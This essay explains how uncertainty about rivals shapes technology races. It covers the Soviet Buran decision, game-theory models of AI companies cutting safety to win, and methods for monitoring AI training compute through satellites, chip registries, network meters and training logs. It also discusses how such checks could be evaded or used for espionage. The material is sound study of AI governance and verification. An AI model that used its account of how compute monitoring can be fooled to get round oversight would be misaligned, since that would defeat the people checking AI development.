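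In June 1974 TsNIIMash and five other institutes reported that a Soviet shuttle would make little economic sense either. The leadership went ahead anyway. The first aim in its decree of 17 February 1976 was to counter the "likely adversary" and its military use of space. The decree required a spacecraft that could carry 30 tons to orbit and 20 tons back, compared with 29.5 and 14.5 tons for the American shuttle. The Soviets could not work out what the American shuttle was for, so they responded by ordering a similar one, which would let them do whatever the Americans turned out to be planning.

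### The plan to bomb Moscow

A more dramatic explanation, which became popular in Russia and abroad, is that a secret study by the mathematicians Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze frightened the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, into approving Buran. The researcher Pavel Shubin found the study in a Russian archive in 2019, and The Space Review's *Target Moscow* sets out the study's argument.

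The two men began with the mass of the orbiter, the winged part of the shuttle that returned to Earth. It made up about two thirds of what the rocket put into orbit, so a rocket of the same power without an orbiter could carry three times the cargo. They also found that the shuttle manoeuvred poorly in space and had an advantage only in the atmosphere, where its wings let it land up to 2,040 kilometres to one side of its path. The Air Force had asked for this ability. The Earth turns about that far at California's latitude during a ninety-minute orbit, so a shuttle launched from Vandenberg Air Force Base could circle the planet once and land where it had started.

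They concluded that such a short flight was for bombing or reconnaissance. In their scenario, the shuttle approached Moscow from the south, because most Soviet early-warning radars faced north. It dived to 67 kilometres, released a nuclear bomb that would land three or four minutes later, climbed out of the atmosphere with its engines and glided home to California.

Gleb Lozino-Lozinsky, who designed Buran's airframe, called this "nonsense". The shuttle's cargo doors were on top and could not open during re-entry, which the study did not address. The mathematicians had also misread an American report that called the Pentagon an important future user of the shuttle, thinking it meant the main user. They knew that the shuttle would carry civilian laboratories but dismissed these as "good cover". Sikharulidze had worked on re-entry paths for Soviet lunar capsules, which skipped off the atmosphere,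 and his bombing dive resembled one of those paths.

Mstislav Keldysh, the academician who had told Bernard Lovell in 1963 that the Soviet Union had rejected a crewed Moon landing, was sceptical at first. He allowed half an hour for a meeting about the study, but it lasted two and a half hours, and he signed the report on 24 March 1976. Day's *Nuking Moscow with a Space Shuttle* points out, citing the historian Bart Hendrickx, that the decree was by then five weeks old. Emil Popov, an official who attended many of the meetings that led to the decree, denied that the study had played any part in it. Siddiqi thinks the study strengthened a commitment that the leadership had already made.

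This corrects the date but doesn't change the basic story. Soviet leaders did build Buran because they thought the shuttle was a military threat, and the earlier suspicions at TsNIIMash probably contributed. Most of the evidence for those suspicions comes from memoirs, and historians do not know when TsNIIMash did its calculations or what Soviet spies were reporting. Most Soviet records of the decision are still secret.

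### What Buran cost

The Russian news site www1.ru (2025) puts the total cost of Buran and its rocket, Energia, at about 16.5 billion rubles. That is roughly four or five times what the N1 cost, though prices changed between the two programmes. Stepan Mikoyan, who directed Buran's flight tests, said in Smithsonian magazine's *White Elephant* that nobody could give an exact cost for developing Buran. The Central Committee would decide to build something, he said, and "just throw rubles at it until it was done".

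Buran flew once, without a crew, on 15 November 1988. It circled the Earth twice and landed under computer control. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Buran reusable orbiter*, launching about 20 tons on Energia and Buran would have cost 270 million rubles, compared with 5.5 million on a Proton. The cosmonaut Igor Volk recalled that none of the other design bureaus was making satellites to fit the cargo bay. The program's funding ran out in the early 1990s.

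Fear of the American shuttle explains only part of what the Soviet Union spent on Energia and Buran. Glushko, who had cancelled the N1 in 1974, wanted a giant rocket of his own, and reportedly saw Buran mainly as a load heavy enough to show what Energia could lift. He designed Energia so that it could also fly without Buran. The Soviet Union might have paid for something like Energia even if its analysts had understood the American shuttle perfectly. But it would have had much less reason to build Buran, since its own institutes had said in 1974 that a shuttle was not worth having.

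### Uncertainty about quantity and about purpose

Americans in 1960 knew what an ICBM was for and disagreed about how many the Soviets had. A photograph could help settle this, and so could a photograph of an empty field. Uncertainty about quantity shrank as the satellites covered more ground, even though Khrushchev never admitted to anything. (Uncertainty about future quantities remained, because those depended on what the Soviet leaders wanted.)

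Soviet analysts were uncertain about the American shuttle's purpose. They knew its cargo capacity, landing range and planned number of flights, and each figure made them more suspicious because none made sense for a civilian spacecraft meant to save money. Publishing more figures would probably not have helped, because the analysts needed a believable reason for building it. The real reason was that the Americans had fooled themselves about the cost, which was hard for a suspicious rival to believe.

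American openness was also incomplete. The British magazine Flight had described two of the shuttle's planned missions from Vandenberg, one to deliver a large satellite and one to retrieve it, each in a single orbit. The second would have brought back 11,340 kilograms, which Day notes was the mass of a secret American spy satellite called HEXAGON. NASA could hardly explain that in public. The mathematicians correctly worked out that the Air Force wanted single-orbit flights from California but, without knowing why, concluded that the purpose was to drop a bomb. NASA had planned both missions to avoid Soviet territory.

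The Americans had a similar problem with Buran, which was a state secret until 1987. In December 1984 a satellite photographed two Soviet orbiters at an airfield. According to The Space Review, the pictures showed that the programme was large and expensive, but the United States knew little about why the Soviets had started it.

The shuttle's flights did not end the suspicion that it was a weapon. From 1981 it launched satellites and carried laboratories, and it never flew from Vandenberg. But *Space system "Shuttle," part of USA's nuclear attack arsenal?* (Korhonen, 2013) describes a 1986 Soviet civil-defence booklet that still listed it among American nuclear weapons. In his 2017 memoirs, published six years after the last shuttle landed, Sikharulidze stood by his study and picked out three missions on which he thought the shuttle could have dived on Moscow.

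## What formal models say about races between uncertain rivals

Ignorance about a rival seems to have raised Soviet spending on Buran and lowered American spending on Apollo after 1964. Economists and other theorists have used models to study when, in general, ignorance makes a race faster or more dangerous. They make a few assumptions about what the competitors want and what each can see, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only their own choice. Most of the numbers in these models are invented, so the useful results are the direction of each effect and the reason for it.

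### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

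A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1, and the team does not mind who wins when *e* = 0.

If two teams race with *e* and µ both equal to 1, neither knows any capability, even its own, and both choose the same safety level *s*, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε. A win has an expected utility of *s*, so the team gains *s*ε. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected utility by ε/2. The gain and loss balance at *s* = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 1/2.

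Now suppose that both teams know both capabilities and that one leads by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the follower can win by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, and its AI will then work with about that probability. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to challenge as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that still lets it win, which is its lead Δ divided by *e*, capped at 1. With *e* = 1, its safety level equals its lead. The gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/3, so the average chance of disaster is 2/3. The general formulas in *Racing to the precipice* give the same results. For *n* teams and small enough µ, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*) when no team knows any capabilities and 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when every team knows all of them.

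Knowledge makes this race more dangerous because the follower can see exactly how much safety it would have to give up to win, and the leader has to cut its own safety until the follower is no longer tempted to do so. The lead is also below 1/2 in three races out of four, and in those races the leader takes less care than it would without that knowledge. In about one race in five the lead is below 1/10, and the leader accepts a chance of disaster above 90 per cent.

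Armstrong and his co-authors defended the assumption that a team does not know its own capability by arguing in 2013 that researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A company today knows a good deal about its own models, so the effect of secrecy is better judged by comparing teams that know only their own capability with teams that know each other's too. In the example above, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that number. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3. The chance of disaster is therefore 2/3, the same as when the teams know each other's capabilities, so secrecy makes no difference on average.

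With other values it does make a difference. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, worked out from the same formulas.

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (µ) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows only itself | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Openness is safer than secrecy in the second row, where the teams are less hostile. A team that knows it is half a point ahead in capability takes every precaution, because a rival that values the leader's success half as much as its own won't take risks to prevent it. A team that doesn't know its rival's capability can't be sure of such a lead, and even one with the highest possible capability gives up a third of its safety.

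In the bottom row, skill matters much more than corner-cutting, and secrecy is safer. When each team knows only its own capability, it takes risks only if that capability is below 2. A team taking risks can then win only if the other team's capability is also below 2, which happens in a quarter of races. When everyone knows everything, the leader takes risks whenever the two teams are close, which happens in 44 per cent of races.

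Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information increases the danger. In their model, this always holds when teams learn their own skill level rather than remaining ignorant of it. The model gives no general answer on whether companies should reveal their progress to each other. Armstrong and colleagues advised encouraging sharing where enmity and the importance of skill are both low, and secrecy where either is higher. With enmity (*e*) and the importance of skill (µ) both equal to 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent, whether or not the teams know each other's skill levels.

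### Races in which rivals can respond

In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and then learn who won. Real companies can watch each other and change course, so knowing more about a rival may also help both sides hold back. Armstrong and his co-authors recognised this possibility in a footnote, warning that secrecy could hinder trust and therefore agreements.

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that advance a technology at the same speed until they permanently stop. Each advance raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. The risk comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so it vanishes once both have stopped. If the firms can see each other perfectly, neither goes past the point where the risk of advancing further would outweigh the added profit even if its rival had stopped. A firm is willing to stop there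 because its rival will see the stop and has no reason to go on alone.

If news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival unknowingly races on, and the danger continues. When the news is slow enough, stopping first is never worthwhile, and both firms may race until disaster strikes. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster, but racing for ever becomes self-sustaining only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. A joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing on, so even a small chance that the rival notices in time justifies stopping.

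The result changes if each firm in the same example thinks there is only about a one-in-twelve chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, two willing firms can still stop together on a date that both expect. If news arrives somewhat faster, each would rather keep racing until it has seen the other stop, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.6, because a willing rival will then follow quickly. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore mean that a race that might have stopped never does.

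In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the leading AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several competitors voiced support. That month, Fudenberg and Koh modeled the idea in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms choose their speed at every moment. Disaster is possible only when the leading technology is ahead of safety research, which advances at its own steady pace. Two firms could keep growing at that pace without danger. But each is tempted to go faster, and can do so unseen if its rival learns about its internal models only after a lag.

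How much the lag in seeing each other's work matters depends on how dangerous it is for firms to get ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, they cannot sustain a shared pace, however short the lag. When it is high enough, they can sustain one at any lag, because running ahead is not worth the risk even in secret. In between, they can sustain one only if the lag is short.

A worked example shows how the limit arises. It uses values for profits, discounting and safety progress that appear elsewhere in the same paper, with a constant danger in the middle range. If the lag is *L*, a firm that secretly races can expect a payoff of

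(1 − exp(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + exp(−2.4*L*)/2.9,

compared with 0.4 for keeping to the shared pace. With no lag, cheating pays only 0.345. The two payoffs are equal when *L* is about 0.61, and with any longer lag the firms cannot sustain the agreement. In 0.61 units of time, a firm racing flat out could more than triple its profits if its rival stood still. By the time the rival found out, the cheat would have a lead that it could keep.

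Racing together is an equilibrium whatever the lag, so openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. A firm could still gain by revealing its internal progress early, for instance by giving access to outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models.

In these models, whether knowing about rivals is dangerous or helpful depends largely on whether the rivals can respond to each other. In Armstrong's model, learning that a rival is close can only give a team a reason to cut safety, because the race ends before anyone can reciprocate restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's firms have time to reward restraint and punish cheating. AI companies release new models every few months, so their race looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's. But a company that thought the next model would decide the race for good would have little reason to care how its rivals responded, and the last stretch of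 the race might then look like Armstrong's.

### When a warning gives away a lead

In all these models the theorist decides how much the rivals can see. According to Ding, the same is true of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), which examines how incomplete information about capabilities affects investment in safety, and of *The simple game theory of AI race* by Biais, Landier and Vives (2026). *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) instead lets a laboratory choose what to reveal. Public warnings pose a problem for the laboratory because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a warning also suggests that it is ahead.

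In Ding's model, a laboratory tests its AI and may find proof of a dangerous capability. It can publish the proof, which helps outsiders defend themselves, or stay silent. A rival then decides whether to make its next big investment early. The rival does not learn directly how advanced the laboratory is, but it gains more from investing early if the laboratory has made a breakthrough and the rival could still catch up.

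Ding's numerical example shows when the rival will hurry. Hurrying gains it 10 if the sender is advanced and nothing otherwise. It costs 3, plus another 3 if the danger is real, because rushing a dangerous technology makes an accident more likely. Once a warning has proved the danger, hurrying pays only if the chance that the sender is advanced is at least

(3 + 3)/10 = 60%.

In general this threshold is (*c* + *h* − *v*<sub>L</sub>)/(*v*<sub>H</sub> − *v*<sub>L</sub>). Here *c* is the ordinary cost of hurrying, *h* is the extra cost when the danger is real, *v*<sub>H</sub> is the gain when the sender is advanced, and *v*<sub>L</sub> is the gain when it is not.

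Before any warning, the rival thinks there is a 22 per cent chance that the other laboratory is advanced, and it keeps to its planned pace. But 70 per cent of laboratories that find a danger are advanced. If they all had to publish their findings, the rival would therefore hurry after every warning, even though each warning showed that hurrying was more dangerous than the rival had thought.

Voluntary warnings are different, because advanced laboratories are less willing to send them. Being pursued lowers an advanced laboratory's payoff by 3 and a less advanced one's by only 1, since the latter has less of a lead to lose. Suppose a warning adds 4 to its sender's payoff, but preparing it, for example by having the findings checked and sensitive details removed, subtracts 3. With the same evidence, the less advanced laboratory publishes and the advanced one stays silent.

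The rival knows this, so it treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress. If it always hurried after a warning, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that hurrying would no longer be worthwhile. If it never hurried, those laboratories would send warnings, and hurrying would be worthwhile again. In equilibrium, the rival hurries after 61 per cent of warnings, and exactly 60 per cent of the laboratories that send them are advanced.

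A government that wanted more warnings might reward laboratories for sending them. The table shows what happens in Ding's example as the reward grows. The percentages of laboratories are shares of those with a dangerous finding.

| Reward for a warning | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Warnings after which the rival hurries | Change in chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
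| 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 points |
| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 points |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 points |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 points |

A larger reward leads some laboratories to send warnings when they would otherwise have stayed silent. If the rival's behaviour did not change, a larger share of senders would be advanced, so the rival hurries more often, until enough advanced laboratories stop sending warnings. In each of the top three rows, 60 per cent of senders are advanced. An official who checked that the warnings were genuine and came from the same mixture of laboratories as before would notice nothing wrong.

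A warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points because outsiders can protect themselves, and a hurrying rival raises it by 4. Without a reward, a laboratory that would suffer in an accident publishes only if it expects the warning to do more good than harm, so voluntary warnings reduce the risk. This reasoning fails if the warning protects the laboratory's own users while the rival's haste endangers other people. A reward makes it worthwhile to publish even when the harm is greater. In this example, small rewards still help, but large ones make an accident more likely than if nobody had published a warning.

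Ding finds that adding a confidential channel for reporting to the defenders, alongside the public one, works better. When the reward is 3.25, about a third of the advanced laboratories that make reports use the confidential channel, and the rival hurries after only 8 per cent of public warnings instead of 61. The chance of an accident falls by 0.159 points, more than six times as much as before.

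The model depends on the rival thinking it can still catch up. If the lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage the rival instead. Economists who study patent races have concentrated on this second case. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when a firm can discourage a rival from continuing by revealing its own progress. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) look at milestones from which a rival learns both that a goal is achievable and that the rival is further behind than it thought. They find that firms announce such milestones when the discouragement outweighs the encouragement. An advanced laboratory in that position would have good reason to announce its progress, so silence would suggest that a laboratory was behind.

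The dummy Apollo flight of 1964 seems to have spurred the Soviet Moon programme and Apollo 8 to have discouraged it. In AI, Ding points to Anthropic's public warning about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and to OpenAI's rush to work on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Only the Navier–Stokes case offers much evidence that one lab was chasing another, because the public record does not show that Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's plans.

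### What uncertainty does to budgets

Most of these models are about risk and speed, and Armstrong's teams do not spend any money at all. For spending, return to the two firms that split a $100 billion market in proportion to what they spend. One firm knows that its rival spends either 25 or 100 billion, with equal chances. If it knew the figure was 25, its best choice would be to spend 25 too. If it knew the figure was 100, it would stay out. On average it would spend 12.5. If it cannot find out which is true, it does best to spend the amount *x* at which one more billion brings in exactly one billion on average:

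½ × 2,500/(*x* + 25)² + ½ × 10,000/(*x* + 100)² = 1.

The answer is about 19. Secrecy raises the firm's spending by half because it keeps the firm in a race it would sometimes have abandoned.

Now suppose that the rival spends either 25 or, because its programme has quietly failed, only 1. A firm that knew which was true would spend 25 or 9, an average of 17. One that doesn't know spends about 15. It wastes money if the rival has failed, but it saves more by spending cautiously against a healthy one. A rival's hidden failure does not always lead to overinvestment, then, and the mere suspicion of one can make a firm spend less. (Both examples hold the rival's spending fixed, whereas a real rival would adjust.)

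Some firms may be spending too little because they don't realise that they are behind. Zoë Cullen and colleagues ran an experiment through the Bank of Italy on how firms respond to their rivals' technology. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark* describes those firms as playing catch-up without knowing that they were losing. Giving them better information would presumably speed up the race.

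Uncertainty about rivals makes little difference to spending when companies spend mainly because the prize is large, as in the winner-take-most market of *The AI investment race*. A company in such a market that learned its rival's exact position would still want to win, unless it was hopelessly behind.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that giving firms more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but whether it also makes disaster more likely depends on the size of the market. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off, and the effect of extra resources on the risk of disaster reverses. So a company's budget is a poor guide to how careful it is being.

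Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may release an AI too early to gain the advantage of being first, or hold back to learn from their rivals' releases. Firms can learn by waiting only if they can see how those releases turned out. A company that hides what went wrong with its model therefore gives its rivals less reason to wait, and they may repeat its mistake.

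The models also predict how an AI company would react to learning a rival's secret. If uncertainty has been raising the company's spending, it should spend less after learning that the rival is too far ahead to catch. If it learns that the two are level, it will probably spend more. The effect on safety testing is harder to predict. Learning that they are level would give the company reason to cut testing if both expect the race to end soon, but it could help them agree to slow down if they expect to compete for years.

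## What outsiders can see of an AI training run

Real companies and governments, unlike the firms in a formal model, have to rely on the evidence they can find. Much of it is physical, because the chips for a large training run need buildings, electricity and cooling. Outsiders can estimate the size of these facilities fairly well, as CIA analysts did at Complex J, but they learn much less about what the chips are being used for.

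### Chips, power and permits

A handful of companies design most AI chips, so their sales show roughly how much compute the world is adding. Export figures can also help outsiders estimate the most compute a country could have. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, if exported in 2026, would give China more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. Such totals don't show which company gets the chips, and they leave out smuggled ones.

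Electricity figures have the same weakness. In Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, internet data services used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, up 85 per cent in a year, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). Spread over the 4,344 hours of those six months, that is

4,000,000,000 ÷ 4,344 ≈ 920,000 kilowatts,

or 920 megawatts (MW) on average. But the city had attracted 84 data centre projects by the end of 2025, and the total covers all of them, including any that do ordinary internet work. Power companies sometimes name a customer. In May 2025 the utility in Memphis, Tennessee, announced that Elon Musk's company xAI was receiving 150 MW at one site and had asked for 150 more.

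American developers also have to apply for permits. Because diesel engines pollute the air, an application usually lists how many backup diesel generators a data centre will have and how powerful they will be. Their combined power is often close to what the whole site needs, though this is less true of the largest sites. Applications may also include blueprints.

A permit records a plan, and a company may build less or more than the permit covers. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025. In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. The company began removing the extra turbines after local people complained, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

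### From fans to chips at Abilene

In the 1960s only governments had satellite photographs. Now anyone can buy them, for between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. They are most useful while a data centre is being built. In April 2025 the company Khazna announced that it had finished the steel structures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A photograph from earlier that month shows that builders had not yet laid all the foundations, and in August the Federation found that the steel was only nearing completion.

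Finished AI data centres are recognisable because they give off so much heat. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips, a little over two metres tall, draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research organisation Epoch AI. The cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch AI estimates from this equipment how many chips are inside.

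One of its estimates is for Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Photographs of the site show rows of rectangular cooling units, each with 24 fans. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its staff compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number of fans predicts how much heat a unit can remove. They then calculate

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

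IT power is the electricity that the computers themselves use. The overhead allows for other sources of heat, such as lighting.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) gives six estimates of the total power for each building at Abilene, some based on cooling equipment and others on the number of chips or company statements. They range from 139 to 190 MW. Epoch AI chose 147 MW, of which the computers account for 103 MW.

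The last step is to divide by the power each chip needs. The Nvidia B200 chips in the first building use up to about 1,200 watts each, and Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server and the network:

103,000,000 ÷ (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 49,000 chips.

Epoch AI's own figure is about 50,000 chips per building. Each chip has roughly two and a half times the computing power of an H100, the older Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as a unit. Each building therefore has the equivalent of about 127,000 H100s, and all eight together have just over a million.

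Epoch AI estimates that 80 per cent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a building like this one, where the fans are the only evidence, an estimate of 103 MW could therefore mean 74 to 144 MW, or 35,000 to 69,000 chips. In theory, the estimate of cooling capacity could be off by a factor of two. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its cooling model gave 77 to 118 per cent of that figure. But it had adjusted the model using those same cases, so errors at new sites may be larger.

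In September 2026 Oracle said that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, which is exactly six times the 103 MW per building that the site's developer, Crusoe, had already reported. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because it mostly shows that the two companies agree.

A Google building in Omaha is a better test of counting fans. It has seven cooling towers with two large fans each, from which the model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling, close to the roughly 212 MW implied by the water flow listed in a permit. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates the computers in each building there at only 79 MW, so cooling equipment can greatly overstate the computing capacity inside.

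Misidentifying equipment causes worse errors. At Fairwater, Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. American analysts similarly mistook the N1's railway for the foundations of a moving tower.

### When the computers are switched on

Two more buildings at Abilene looked complete from the air on 24 March 2026. A month later, Oracle said that 200 MW was operational there, enough for only the first two buildings. Epoch AI therefore moved its estimate for the two that had looked complete to May. It estimated 1 November for the last two buildings by assuming that they would take as long as an earlier one.

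In China, where companies and local authorities publish less about individual sites, analysts look for smaller clues. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) treats a building as operational partly because some cooling fans have coloured smears in satellite photographs. The satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so the smears are a sign that the fans were turning. Parked cars and water vapour above the cooling towers are also evidence of activity.

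A wrong guess about the type of chip in a data center could distort an estimate of its computing power more than miscounting a row of fans. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, while the first two buildings at Abilene had 206 MW and 255,000. Each megawatt at Abilene therefore provides about two and a half times as much computing. Photographs from above don't show which chips a building contains, so analysts infer it from who has been buying which chips.

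Many data centres are missing from the count. By December 2026 Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a likely range of 30 to 79 per cent. Smaller sites attract less attention, and Amazon's standard design, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, has no obvious cooling fans outside.

### What papers and released models give away

AI developers used to publish enough for outsiders to calculate the size of a training run. OpenAI's 2020 paper on its GPT-3 model gave the number of weights, 175 billion, and the amount of text, about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to run the text through the model and four to work out how to adjust the weights. So the total was about

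6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations,

almost exactly the figure in the paper. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld both the size of the model and the compute, citing competition and safety.

A released model is the best evidence of what its developer can do, because anyone can test it. Its price and speed are also clues to its size, since larger models cost more to run. But a developer can sell access at a loss or offer a smaller model than its best one, and a newly released model may already be months old.

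### What the buildings cannot show

The million H100-equivalents at Abilene could perform about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second at full speed. At a third of that speed, they could do about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in ninety days, enough for one training run of that size or fifty runs at the size where California's law begins to apply. OpenAI could also use the chips to answer customers' questions, and a view from above would not show which it was doing.

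Outsiders often do not even know who is using a data centre. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) lists ByteDance, TikTok's owner, only as a possible owner and user of the chips at one large Chinese site. American AI companies rent much of their compute from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for a particular building are often secret.

Outsiders can't see better algorithms either. A developer that learns to train an equally good model with half the compute has in effect doubled the size of its data centre without adding any chips. Two companies with identical buildings could therefore have capabilities a year apart, and the one with fewer chips could be ahead.

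Failed runs are also invisible from outside. A run that goes wrong after six weeks has used about as much electricity as one that went well, and the chips can start on something else the same day. American analysts eventually spotted the wreckage of the first N1 in the desert, but a failed training run leaves no similar evidence. Outsiders cannot count a developer's failures, so they cannot tell whether a company that has a quiet year is struggling or keeping a good model to itself.

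### What agreed checks would add

A developer or government that wanted to reassure its rivals could let them check some of these things. In 43 sessions of the tabletop game Intelligence Rising between 2020 and 2024, players representing countries and companies sometimes agreed to slow AI down. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), who ran the games, report in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* that deception was common even when players had agreed to this. Players in a game risk less than real governments do, but real rivals would have the same reason to cheat if nobody could check.

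| Check | What it would prove | What it would expose | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | Where a developer's large sites are, and their size | Little that satellites cannot already show | Only where companies choose to publish |
| Chip registry | That owners still have the chips they bought | How much compute each owner has | No international one |
| Logs and network monitoring | That chips ran what their owner declared | When runs happen and how big they are, and perhaps the model | No agreed system |
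| Inspectors | That a site matches its declaration | Equipment and layout | In arms control, but not for AI |
| Government testing before release | What a model can do in the areas tested | The model itself, to the testers | Yes, mostly voluntary |

Satellite images would be more useful if countries agreed to declare all their large data centres, because finding an undeclared one would then be evidence of cheating. The Federation recommends satellite images as one of several methods for checking such an agreement.

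A chip registry would record each advanced chip and its owner, and inspectors could check a random sample. Suppose an owner has secretly moved 2 per cent of its registered chips elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 150, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.98<sup>150</sup> ≈ 95%.

This is true whether the owner has registered a hundred thousand chips or a million, so the inspections could be cheap. They would not catch unregistered chips, such as those smuggled or made in a secret factory.

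The next problem is finding out what the chips are doing. Chips that are training one large model have to exchange results constantly, while those answering users' questions can work in small groups. A meter on the cables between groups could show whether thousands of chips were training a model together by measuring how much data passes, without reading it. This would work best for pre-training, because in much of post-training the model generates answers and learns from them, which looks more like serving customers. Developers may also learn to train with less traffic between chips.

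Training logs would give more detail. Developers save copies of a model's weights as training goes on. An inspector could choose a short stretch of the run at random, repeat the calculations from one saved copy and check that they led to the next. A developer would find it hard to fake a log that passed many such checks. Some failures would also appear in the logs as runs that stopped early. But the inspector would need the weights and some of the training data, which are among the most valuable things a developer has, so the calculations would probably have to be repeated on a machine that never left the developer's building.

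### Would checks leak secrets?

Checks on training runs could tip off competitors about a coming model. Charnock and colleagues raised the same worry about disclosure. Inspectors from a rival country might learn much more by walking through a data hall, and their government could use them as spies.

The usual reply is that rivals can check one agreed fact without revealing anything else. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in a paper on where geopolitical rivals could cooperate on AI safety research, mention the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft beforehand to confirm that it carried only the agreed sensors, or supply its own aircraft. In AI, rivals could design a network meter together, take some of the meters apart to look for hidden functions, and use the rest to report only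 whether traffic had stayed below a limit.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification research may be particularly suitable for rivals to do together. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on ways to verify limits on nuclear weapons while they were still enemies. But Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a partner could hide a backdoor in equipment that both sides built.

The reply is convincing for declared data centres, since anyone can already buy satellite photographs of them. It is less convincing for workloads, because engineers would first have to build meters that a hostile government could not fool or use for spying. It hardly applies to testing a model before release, because the testers have to use the model and the developer has to trust them to keep quiet. Even if nothing leaked except the agreed answer, learning that a rival was level with them might make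 some competitors race harder.

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) recommends that the British and American government institutes that test AI models share their testing standards freely with foreign counterparts, and decide case by case whether to share test results for released models. She would keep pre-release results private by default, because a leak could help competitors and lead companies to stop cooperating. Her advice is sensible, but it means that even friendly governments would learn little about one another's unreleased models.

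### The American framework and the Manchester Compact

Testing before release is the most advanced of these checks. Before President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had submitted models to the US Commerce Department for security tests, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order gave officials sixty days to design a voluntary framework.

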